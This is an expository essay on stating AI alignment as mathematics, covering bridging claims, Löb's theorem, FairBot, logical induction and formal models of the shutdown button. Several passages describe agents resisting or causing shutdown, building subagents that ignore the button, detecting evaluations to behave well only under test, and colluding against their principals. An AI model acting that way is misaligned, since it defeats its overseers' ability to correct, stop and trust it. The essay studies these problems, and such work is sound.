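# Can alignment be reduced to well-posed mathematical questions?

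## What it takes for a theorem to settle a question about AI

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Most alignment researchers run experiments in which they train a model, test it, and look for behaviour nobody wanted. A smaller number have tried to state parts of the problem as mathematics, hoping to learn something about real systems from a proof or a refutation. This requires well-posed questions, which are stated in defined terms and whose correct answers everyone would recognise. Such questions are needed more urgently now that AI systems prove major open conjectures, because an exact statement may be harder to find than its proof.

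*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) introduces mathematicians to the vocabulary, which comes mostly from economics and machine learning. An agent alternates between receiving observations and acting. Its policy is a rule for what to do after each possible history of observations, written π(a | h), the probability of action a after history h. A utility function u assigns a number to each way events might unfold. The textbook agent follows the policy that maximizes the average of u over the futures its world model predicts. A world model is a formal account of how the environment responds to actions, and it can be wrong. Levine imagines a delivery drone with perfectly friendly aims that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map marks a highway as the customer's address.

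A reward function is the numerical score that developers use to train or evaluate a policy. Levine notes that a system trained on a reward often does not end up with that reward as its utility function, especially where the conditions of use differ from those of training. The reward may also be a poor match for what the developers wanted. They rarely have a formula for that, so they score a proxy, a measurable objective in place of the intended one. A company might want its recommender system to benefit users, but leave "benefit" undefined and count the minutes users spend on the platform. Content that leaves people angry or addicted can then score well because it holds their attention.

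The recommender example raises a basic question for researchers, which is whether a system pursues what people intended and will keep doing so when conditions change or its abilities grow. Levine illustrates changed conditions with an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right, which looked exactly like going for the coin until somebody moved the coin. On growing ability, Jan Leike (2026) writes in *Alignment is not solved* that many of the methods used at Anthropic, the AI company where he works, rely on people reading and understanding what a model does. He expects that those methods will no longer work in the same way once models act in ways people cannot follow.

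Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction or shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people in charge. Resisting correction is first on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's list of ways an AI might seek power that nobody meant it to have. The list also includes manipulating its own training and misrepresenting facts that bear on safety, such as its own motives.

That last item is why researchers also ask whether people could tell. A model may behave well in a test because it has detected that it is being tested. Leike reports that Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that had made its model Claude Opus 4.5 especially prone to detect evaluations. The finished model detected them much less and also misbehaved much less. His best guess is that this awareness accounts for only a small part of the improvement Anthropic has measured in its models. Since this is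 a guess, a theorem about what a model does when nobody is testing it would be useful.

### Statement, success criterion, bridging claim

For a theorem to settle any of these matters, someone has to write a formal statement in defined terms and set a success criterion, the condition that a theorem, an algorithm or a counterexample must meet to count as an answer. Someone also has to defend a bridging claim, the informal claim that the formal statement captures the real-world property people care about. Neither a proof of the statement nor any amount of checking can establish the bridging claim, because the real-world property is not formally defined.

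Levine gives an example in which a correct proof fails to settle the user's question. The designers of a hypothetical tool for proving inequalities define its job exactly. Given some hypotheses H and a proposed inequality I, the tool must either return a formal proof that H implies I, which software can check step by step, or answer "unknown". When a mathematician uses it, the tool returns a correct proof of a weaker statement than the one the mathematician had in mind.

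For example, suppose the user wants a proof that x² + xy + y² ≥ 0 for all real x and y, but the version that reaches the tool covers only nonnegative x and y. The weaker version is trivial, since no term on the left can then be negative. The full version takes an idea, such as rewriting the left side as (x + y/2)² + 3y²/4. The checker correctly accepts the trivial proof, since the statement has defined terms and the proof meets the success criterion. But the bridging claim, that this was the inequality the user meant, is false. Levine classes this failure as a gap in the definition of the desired behaviour, as distinct from gaps in how the designers measured, trained or tested the tool.

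A question can also lack a success criterion. "Describe what this network will do on inputs unlike its training data" has fairly exact terms, since a network is a function with known weights, but nobody has specified how good the description must be.

Sometimes the mathematics is beyond dispute and the only difficulty is establishing whether it applies to real AI systems. Levine states a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that if an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms (one of which rules out cycles), then some utility function ranks the gambles exactly as the agent does. Whether a given language model has such preferences is an empirical question. *Agent foundations*, an essay on the mathematical study of what agents are, says that axioms and theorems can be valid mathematics without reflecting anything in reality, whereas people in that field use mathematics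 to understand something in the world.

### Two definitions that came to be accepted

Bridging claims can succeed. At least two formal definitions of everyday ideas are now so widely accepted that people rarely notice the bridging claims behind them.

In 1936 Alan Turing was working on the Entscheidungsproblem, which asks for a mechanical procedure to decide whether any given formula of logic is provable. To prove that no such procedure exists, he first had to define "procedure". He proposed that a number is computable if a machine of a certain simple kind can write down its decimal expansion. He wrote that all possible arguments for this proposal are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition", and for that reason rather unsatisfactory as mathematics (reprinted in Epstein and Carnielli, 1989, *Turing and Post on Computability*).

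Turing's main argument analyzes a person calculating with pencil and squared paper, which can be treated as a single strip of squares. The person can use only finitely many symbols, because among infinitely many some would differ too little to tell apart. They can take in only a limited number of squares at once (nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number). Only finitely many states of mind matter. Any operation, however complicated, can be split into steps that change at most one symbol or shift attention by a limited distance. Turing then described a machine with one internal configuration for each state of mind and one move for each such step.

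Turing gave a second version of his argument for readers uneasy about "states of mind". A person doing a computation can always stop, leave a note of instructions, and come back later, so the note can replace the state of mind.

Turing also proved that his definition covers the same functions as one that Alonzo Church had reached in a quite different way, and he showed that large classes of familiar numbers are computable. His analysis of the clerk was probably the most convincing argument. After it, a sceptic had to name a step that a person could take and the machine could not, and Turing had already gone through the likely candidates. The agreement with Church mattered because two people who start in different places and arrive at the same class of functions have probably found something that doesn't depend on how either of them defined it.

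Emil Post, who published a very similar analysis in the same year without having seen Turing's, objected to calling the bridging claim a definition because doing so "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". He preferred to treat it as a working hypothesis that might come to be accepted as a natural law. He thought that only then would the results about unsolvable problems apply to every method of solution, rather than just to every method that fits a particular formalism.

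It took far longer to define secure encryption. People had used ciphers for two thousand years without seriously asking what it means to break one, the cryptographer Mihir Bellare remarked in Communications of the ACM's *Proofs Probable*. By the early 1980s, designers of public-key systems relied on trapdoor functions, which anyone can compute but which are hard to reverse without a secret. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, compared this to covering your face with a handkerchief. Your mother will still recognise you, and strangers can still see your height and hair colour. Similarly, a function that is hard to reverse on random numbers might be easy to reverse on English sentences, and even if the whole message stays hidden, single facts about it may leak. They had in mind a game of poker over the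 telephone, which is ruined if a player can work out even the suit of a hidden card.

Their definition covers every such leak at once. If an easily computed yes-or-no property of messages holds with probability p, where p is at least one half, an adversary can ignore the encrypted text, always answer "yes", and be right with probability p. The system is ε-secure if, for every such property, no adversary who sees the encrypted text can be right with probability greater than p + ε. For example, if 70 percent of messages mention money, an eavesdropper who always guesses "money" is right 70 percent of the time, and seeing the encrypted text must not raise that probability by more than ε.

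In the journal version of *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) state the idea this way: whatever an adversary can efficiently compute about the message with the encrypted text, the adversary can also efficiently compute without it. The word "efficiently" is essential because, as lecture notes from Boston University explain, the encrypted text and the public key together determine the message completely. The definition requires only that nobody can use that information in a reasonable time.

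No system that always encrypts the same message in the same way can satisfy the definition, because "the encrypted form of this message is an even number" is then a property of the message, and anyone who sees the encrypted form can check it. Encryption therefore has to involve chance, which surprised many people, according to Ronald Rivest in the same magazine article.

Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme sends one bit at a time. The receiver publishes a large number n, the product of two secret primes. To send a 1, the sender picks a random number that leaves the same remainder as some perfect square when divided by n. To send a 0, the sender picks one that does not, from a pool in which the two kinds are equally common. The receiver, who has the primes, can easily tell the two kinds apart. Goldwasser and Micali proved that anyone who could break the scheme could also do this without the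 primes, and they assumed that no efficient method for doing so exists. They acknowledged that they had to assume this because complexity theory was nowhere near proving that sort of hardness.

This definition was convincing partly because, as in Turing's case, it proved equivalent to others. Micali, Rackoff and Sloan (1987), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems*, proved that three very different definitions of security, two from Goldwasser and Micali and one from Andrew Yao, are equivalent, and took this as evidence that the field had found the right one. Pendleton (2013), in *Crypto-Turing in 2012*, notes that earlier writers had defined security by listing the properties they wanted. Such a list might always be missing something. Goldwasser and Micali's definition covers every easily computed property of a message, so nobody has to decide which facts about the message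 are sensitive. MIT News' *Goldwasser and Micali win Turing Award* calls their definitions the gold standard to this day. The theorems still don't cover a thief who copies the secret primes from the receiver's desk, because the adversary in the definition sees only public information and the encrypted text.

### Leike's theorem and Carlsmith's outcome

In *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?*, Leike (2022) sketched what it would take to prove that an AI system is aligned. Researchers would develop a formal theory of what it means for a system to be aligned with the person it serves, precise enough that every statement in it is true or false and a theorem prover can check it. Some fair process would elicit people's values, and developers would train a system accordingly. Someone would then state and prove the theorem "this system is fully aligned".

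Leike said that no such theory existed and that he did not know how to approach it. He could only list what it would have to handle, which leaves alignment roughly where encryption stood before 1982. The theory would have to cope with tasks that the person cannot understand, and with preferences that are biased or contradict each other. It would have to extend to several people and several AI systems. It would also have to settle or avoid the question of which parts of a complicated system make up the agent. He thought the closest existing work was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model in which a machine helps a person whose reward function it has to infer, but he judged that it failed to meet most of these requirements.

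The proof itself would be hard. For a model with 175 billion weights, such as GPT-3, Leike estimated that just writing out the theorem would take at least 175 gigabytes, and that the proof would have to cover about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Stronger provers may help with that, but it is not clear that they would help with another difficulty he raised. Human values are fuzzy, so the specification, the formal description of the behaviour people want, might itself have to be learned from data, perhaps as a second neural network with its own faults. A flawless proof would then show only that one network conforms to another, which is the same problem as with the inequality prover but with much more at stake.

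Four years later, Leike's working measure of alignment was an experimental method, automated auditing. One AI system puts the model in situations designed to tempt it into misbehaving, and another judges the record of its behavior. He calls the method very imperfect but the best metric available.

Carlsmith's account of a solution does not have the form of a theorem. He counts the alignment problem as solved if people have built superintelligent agents, have avoided losing control to them, have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and can safely get these agents to use their main beneficial abilities. He deliberately asks for less than some others do. A solution need not work for every future system or last forever, and it does not require an AI that fully shares the values people would endorse on reflection. In his earlier notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*,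 he adds that nobody strictly needs to verify success, let alone prove or guarantee it, as long as the systems in fact behave.

This describes a target that people would mostly recognise if they reached it, but doesn't define it in precise terms. Carlsmith accepts that his central words, such as what a designer "intended" or when persuasion becomes "manipulation", lack sharp boundaries. He observes that if an AI read its written instructions as permission to kill everyone, we could safely call that behaviour unintended even if the writers had never considered the case. He thinks preventing flagrant failures of that sort would be a lot of progress, but "flagrant" is too vague to be much use in a theorem.

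The two accounts concern different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Carlsmith describes a state of the world that could come about without anyone knowing it had. Leike's theorem would let people know. A much narrower theorem could also be useful on Carlsmith's terms if it showed, for example, that a certain kind of agent will not resist shutdown under stated conditions, and if real systems were agents of that kind. Most formal work on alignment aims at these narrower results, which need a bridging claim that real systems are of the kind the theorem describes. To judge what such a result is worth, one has to know exactly what question it addresses, what it proves, and what must still be assumed.

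## Logical induction and agents that trust their own proofs

One of the earliest programmes of this kind came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In the early 2010s nobody had a smarter-than-human system to experiment on, but MIRI's researchers thought mathematicians could make progress without one. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives their reasoning. It describes an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, given the task of making an oscillator, turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution. Smarter systems might find much stranger shortcuts, so good behaviour in even extensive tests would not justify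 trusting them elsewhere. Developers would also have to understand exactly what problem they wanted the system to solve, and why this system would solve it. Nobody could explain why a particular system would work until it was built, but theorists could already start stating the problem.

Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board, whereas each step of an algebraic calculation follows from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised chess player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. Nobody can build the full tree, but programmers can use the idea to understand what their practical shortcuts are approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence. They accepted that engineers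 often get things working before anyone has a theory, but thought the stakes here were too high for that. They also doubted that people could leave the job to AI, since it is risky to delegate a task before understanding it.

Their agenda lists fourteen "technical problems" and one philosophical one. One problem is how to locate a goal inside a world model. If a system should make diamond, and diamond means a certain arrangement of atoms, someone has to find the atoms in a model that might be an arbitrary computer program. Another is how to determine what "would happen" if a deterministic program did something that it will not in fact do, and others concern shutdown and correction. Few of these problems are well-posed, and finding the right question was a large part of the work. For example, the problem on logical priors is to find a "satisfactory" way to assign starting probabilities to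 statements of logic, but Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that it was unclear which properties such an assignment should have, or even could have.

### An obstacle to self-trust

An AI system that rewrites itself, or builds a successor, has to judge an agent more intelligent than itself. It cannot work out in advance everything the successor would do, because if it could, the successor would not be any smarter. It needs a general argument, something like "my successor reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound too". Engineers often use formal logic for software that must not fail, such as an autopilot, so MIRI began with agents that act only on proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post announcing a draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, calls such agents "tiling" if they approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves,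 so that the pattern repeats.

The trouble comes from a theorem of Martin Löb. Let PA be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Since a proof can be coded as a number, for any sentence φ there is a sentence of arithmetic, written □φ, meaning "PA has a proof of φ". Löb's theorem is then:

If PA proves (□φ → φ), then PA proves φ.

Anyone who trusts PA believes, for every sentence φ, that if PA proves φ, then φ is true (□φ → φ). But PA itself can prove □φ → φ only when it can also prove φ.

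This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to its axioms. The enlarged system then proves that PA has no proof of φ, which amounts to proving that the enlarged system itself is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, it must therefore be inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to PA produces a contradiction, PA proves φ.

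Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in some system T at least as strong as PA, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The agent knows that if the successor takes an action b, then T proves "b is safe". To conclude that b is safe, the agent must be able to prove in T that if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only if T already proves that b is safe. The agent would therefore have to prove the safety of each of the successor's actions separately, which it can't do in advance if the successor is smarter than it is.

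A parent could avoid this problem by using a stronger system, with an added axiom that T's proofs are reliable. It could then approve a successor that uses T. But that successor could approve only agents that use a still weaker system, so an agent meant to improve itself many times would lose reasoning power at each step. Soares and Fallenstein reported only partial solutions, all in toy models. They admitted that the difficulty might look like an artefact of formal logic, since practical agents will mostly reason with probabilities, but noted that many of the same obstacles had reappeared in early attempts at probabilistic logic.

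### The same theorem used for cooperation

Löb's theorem helps in another setting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under the standard analysis, players who cannot inspect each other and play only once should defect. Levine describes the case where the players are programs that can read each other's source code. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. No opponent can exploit it, but it also defects against a program that differs from it only in spacing.

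FairBot, the work of six authors including Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, is less fussy. It searches for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, because each seems to be waiting to prove something about the other. The argument that they cooperate has four steps:

1. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate".
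2. Suppose PA has a proof of φ. Each FairBot will eventually find the proof it needs that the other cooperates, and so it will cooperate. Hence φ is true.
3. Step 2 uses only facts about how the two programs work, and PA can verify those facts. So PA proves □φ → φ.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ. The proof exists, the two searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

FairBot is also safe from exploitation. It cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it never cooperates with a defector as long as PA proves only true statements about what programs do.

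The self-modifying agent got stuck on the same implication that PA proves in step 3. PA can prove it for the FairBots because they are built to make φ true as soon as they find a proof of it. This does not work for "b is safe", because finding a proof that a bridge will stand does not make it stand.

As first stated, FairBot may search forever for a proof. Andrew Critch analysed a version that searches only proofs up to a fixed length, though his argument had a gap. Other researchers have since formalised results about such programs in the proof assistant Lean, using an automated pipeline to generate the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

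How much this matters for safety depends on whether real AI agents will be able to prove things about each other. People can read the weights of a large neural network, but that falls far short of proving that the network will keep an agreement. If agents did become transparent to one another, Levine points out, they could also collude against the people they work for, in ways those people could neither match nor detect.

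### Prices for unproved statements

FairBot either finds a proof or doesn't, but most reasoning about programs, including an agent's reasoning about its successors, has to happen before any proof is available. Such reasoning requires degrees of confidence in logical statements, which ordinary probability theory does not allow. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every provable statement does. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as likely as any statement that implies it, so an ideal probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated anything.

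People had known about this problem since at least 1950, but it was unclear what would count as solving it. Researchers listed properties that a good reasoner should have, much as cryptographers did before Goldwasser and Micali's definition of secure encryption. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen. No method can have all of them, because some provably conflict. For example, no computable method can both become certain of a general law as it sees more and more of its instances and have fully consistent beliefs in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues combined two of the seventeen into one definition, which requires that the method be computable and that nobody be able to exploit it in practice.

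The definition treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner that believes φ with probability 0.7 is willing to buy or sell shares at 70 cents. Each day the reasoner posts prices, and a slow "deductive process" publishes a few more theorems. A trader is a program that computes its trades for day n in time polynomial in n. Its trades must also depend continuously on the prices, so a tiny price change never causes a sudden jump in what it buys.

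On day n, a trader's holdings have a net worth under each assignment of true and false to sentences that fits the theorems published so far and obeys the basic rules of "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if these net worths, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

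Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the statement is proved on day 10, the trader's possible loss peaks at $4.50 on day 9, when no proof yet rules out the shares being worthless. From day 10 every share is worth $1. By day 100 the trader has paid $50 for shares worth $100, and the profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day forever. The trader therefore exploits the market, so the reasoner is not a logical inductor.

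A trader can also profit without learning whether any particular sentence it has bet on is true. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, and a trader buys ten shares of each for $5 in total. If the deductive process then publishes "φ or ψ", at least one set of ten shares is worth $10, so the trader is at least $5 ahead, even if neither φ nor ψ can ever be proved. The possibility of such trades pushes prices towards consistency with the logical relations between sentences.

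"Logical Induction" proves as its main theorem that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The construction starts with a single trader and a rule for adjusting prices. The rule raises the price of whatever the trader would buy, lowers the price of whatever it would sell, and keeps every price between $0 and $1. Since the trader's behaviour is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only what costs $1 and sells only what costs nothing, so it cannot gain. A program can find prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, or at most $1 in total.

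To guard against every efficient trader, the algorithm merges them into one "trading firm". It gives each trader a budget to limit its losses, and shrinks the stakes of traders further down the list to keep the total finite. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so the algorithm only has to set prices that the firm cannot exploit.

The continuity rule is needed to handle self-reference. Consider the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and everyone should buy, and if it is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and everyone should sell. No price is stable if traders switch abruptly from buying to selling, but a stable price exists if they are continuous. Over time, that price settles so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can determine which side it is on.

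### What follows from the criterion

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a related paper, gives the intuition for why such prices are reasonable. If a trader could efficiently spot a pattern in logic that the prices ignored, it could use the pattern to make unlimited money. A logical inductor therefore has to learn the pattern.

A program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though no general proof of this exists, and take an enormous time to run. Let statement n be "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Each statement is easy to write down and can be proved by running the program, but the proof of statement n may not arrive until long after day n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of statement n on day n still approaches $1. Otherwise, a trader could repeatedly buy a share when the price was below, say, 95 cents, wait for the proof, and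 make at least 5 cents, never risking more than about a dollar at once.

When a logical inductor can find no pattern in a series of claims, its probabilities approach the fraction of those claims that are true. For example, if no efficient method predicts the very late digits of π, the inductor comes to give probability 10 percent to each claim that such a digit is a 7, until it has time to calculate the digit.

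A logical inductor also acquires a kind of trust in itself. Roughly, its probability for φ, conditional on its later giving φ more than 95 percent, is at least about 95 percent. Similarly, for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor becomes nearly certain by day n that no proof of a contradiction from PA has f(n) symbols or fewer, though it never becomes certain that PA is consistent. It therefore gains from experience much of the confidence that Gödel's and Löb's theorems prevent a proof-based agent from deriving.

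The two properties in the definition imply ten more of the seventeen desired properties. This is good evidence for the bridging claim that the definition captures part of what we mean by reasoning well with limited time. Similar evidence earlier persuaded people about the definitions of computability and encryption, although in this case nobody has shown that several independent definitions coincide.

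The theorem completely answers a well-posed question. There is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. But the useful properties of these prices hold only eventually, which can take a very long time, and there is no general way to calculate how long. A computable bound on the wait would give a mechanical test for whether a statement is provable, and Turing showed that no such test exists. Before the prices settle, they can be absurd. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a hypothetical inductor that, on day 17, gives ψ a probability of 0.01 and "φ and ψ" a probability of 0.12, which would make the probability of φ given ψ 1,200%.

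"Logical Induction" states that its algorithm is not intended for practical use. The algorithm is extremely slow and has no way of deciding which questions deserve attention. The paper expresses the hope that designers will one day justify practical methods by relating them to the algorithm, as statisticians justify approximations by relating them to exact Bayesian inference, but it gives no such link to a trained neural network. A logical inductor also has beliefs but no goals, so even an exact one would leave open what an agent that used it would try to do. The theorem therefore settled rather little about safety directly. It made one vague problem on MIRI's list precise and solved it, but did not advance the problems about goals and correction.

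### Reviews of the agenda and its end

In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had its technical advisers and several outside academics review MIRI's recent papers. It concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it might fund. One summary of the advisers' discussion likened the work under review to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000.

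A year later it gave $3.75 million over three years. An important reason was a very favourable review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher it considered outstanding. Its advisers were still sceptical about the research on balance, but it now saw a stronger case that the work had some real chance of being extremely valuable. The two verdicts are compatible, because a paper can be excellent mathematics and still have an uncertain connection to safety.

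Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, focused on that connection in a 2017 essay. He thought it fairly unlikely that the work on "highly reliable agent design", the largest part of the agenda, would apply to the AI systems people would actually build. He also noted that few AI researchers were convinced by it, and he found it more promising to train systems to reason the way people do. MIRI's staff replied that they were trying to clear up basic confusions about reasoning and goals, and did not expect anyone to build an AI out of logical inductors or to prove it safe from first principles. Soares and Fallenstein had similarly written in 2014 that a theory too idealised to implement can still provide the concepts for judging practical designs.

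That reply is fair, but it makes the programme hard to assess. If the aim is to be less confused, no theorem can show that anyone has succeeded, and the work has to be judged by whether later designers find its concepts useful. Dewey's doubt has held up better so far. Today's strongest systems are neural networks trained without a theory of ideal reasoning, more or less the situation Soares and Fallenstein hoped to prevent.

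MIRI gradually moved away from this work, though it did not retract any of the mathematics. In 2018 it announced that much of its effort had gone into new research directions, which it would mostly keep private, and it described their aim as "deconfusion". At the end of 2020 it reported that these directions had largely failed. In early 2024 it wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to avert a catastrophe, and that it would prioritize policy and public communication. Its agent foundations team left later that year to work independently.

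Research on some of the old questions has continued since the programme ended. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) return to agents that approve successors like themselves. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not block agents who reason with probabilities, since such an agent can act on high confidence without the proof that the theorem rules out. Armstrong had not shown that these agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

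## Making an agent accept shutdown

MIRI's researchers also wanted to know how to build a corrigible agent. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) required such an agent to accept correction, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it rewrites itself or builds new systems. The paper formalised one small part of this, an agent with a shutdown button. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stop people pressing such a button.

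Their model has three steps. The agent takes an action a₁, makes an observation o that reveals whether the programmers have pressed the button, and takes a second action a₂. The programmers have written a utility function Uₙ for normal operation, which may be flawed, and another, Uₛ, that rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into one utility function U that meets five requirements:

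1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get somebody else to.
4. It builds subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises Uₙ.

The obvious combination uses Uₙ if nobody presses the button and Uₛ if somebody does. Whether this works depends on how much shutdown is worth. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9, but doing either reduces the value of normal operation to 9. If shutdown is worth 0, leaving the button alone yields 5 on average, and obstructing the programmers yields 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If shutdown is worth 20, leaving the button alone yields 15, and getting them to press it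 yields 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. If shutdown is worth 10, the agent has no reason to interfere. But no fixed value will always work, because the value of normal operation can change. If the agent wins the lottery, for example, it has more to lose by shutting down.

### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues tried a remedy based on Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*. Armstrong imagined a person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. A clever AI would simply take control of the detonator or the person, so he wanted it not to care whether the explosives went off. In the shutdown model, this becomes a utility function in two parts:

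U(a₁, o, a₂) = Uₙ(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button

U(a₁, o, a₂) = Uₛ(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody does

where f(a₁) = E[Uₙ | no press; a₁] − E[Uₛ | press; a₁]

The first term of f is the utility the agent would expect after a₁ if nobody pressed the button, and the second is the utility it would expect from shutting down. When the button is pressed, the adjustment adds the first and subtracts the second, so the agent's expected utility is the same whether or not the button is pressed, whatever a₁ is.

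Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, because f does not depend on a₂ and so cannot affect the final choice. They also prove that it will not sacrifice any normal utility to change the probability of a press. Until it observes the button, it behaves exactly like an agent that maximises Uₙ and believes nobody will press. It therefore meets the requirement to shut down and, on one reading, the requirement to pursue Uₙ otherwise.

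But the agent has no incentive to make the systems it builds obey the button. Suppose it runs a building site and is writing software for the heavy machinery. Software that ignores the button is slightly easier to write, so the project is worth 10.01 instead of 10. If somebody presses the button and the machinery keeps running, Uₛ is −1,000 instead of 0. After a press, the agent gets 0 + 10 − 0 = 10 with obedient software and −1,000 + 10.01 + 1,000 = 10.01 with the other software. The adjustment cancels the whole penalty, so the agent chooses the software that ignores the button.

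The agent can also have reasons to cause or prevent a button press. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so that just watching the toss is worth 5. Building an arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10. This is because the agent values every action as if the button will stay unpressed, and with the arm in place, an unpressed button means heads. By the same reasoning, it would dismantle an arm that presses the button on heads. Soares and colleagues thought a different treatment of hypotheticals might fix this. They expected the problem with successors to be harder to fix, because the refund is central to how the method works.

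### The off-switch game

An agent that is indifferent to the button learns nothing when someone presses it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot meant to treat a press as information. The robot tries to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what that utility is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

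Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot defers to a person who always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, which yields 0.6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that deferring to a rational overseer is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

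Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. Deferring then yields 0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e, which beats acting only if e is below 0.4, the probability the robot gives to its action being harmful. In general, a robot that thinks its action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, defers only if the person errs with probability less than 1 − p. A robot that is 99 percent sure will therefore overrule anyone who is wrong more than one time in a hundred. Sometimes it should, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. But a robot stops deferring once it is confident enough, even if its confidence is misplaced. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves, for several models of human error, that a robot facing a fallible person will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

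The result depends on the robot already aiming at what is good for this person, which makes the person's decision evidence about the robot's own goal. If a press came at random half the time, deferring would yield only 0.1 and the robot would do better to act. Giving a robot that aim is itself a difficult open problem, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out, and it requires some way of learning a person's reward function. Soares and colleagues had already described how this could go wrong. An agent told to maximise people's "internal satisfaction", but unsure what produces it, might study whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it would not treat their objection as evidence against the goal itself.

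### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers what happens if developers cannot make agents want what people want. He looks for agents that shut down when somebody presses the button, do not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, where the choice affects only the probability of a press. It has six conditions:

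- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- It predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account.
- It is indifferent between courses of events that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button.
- It doesn't mind shifts of probability between prospects it is indifferent between.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.

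If an agent meets all six conditions and would rather continue than shut down, it will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. If it would rather shut down, it will try to get the button pressed.

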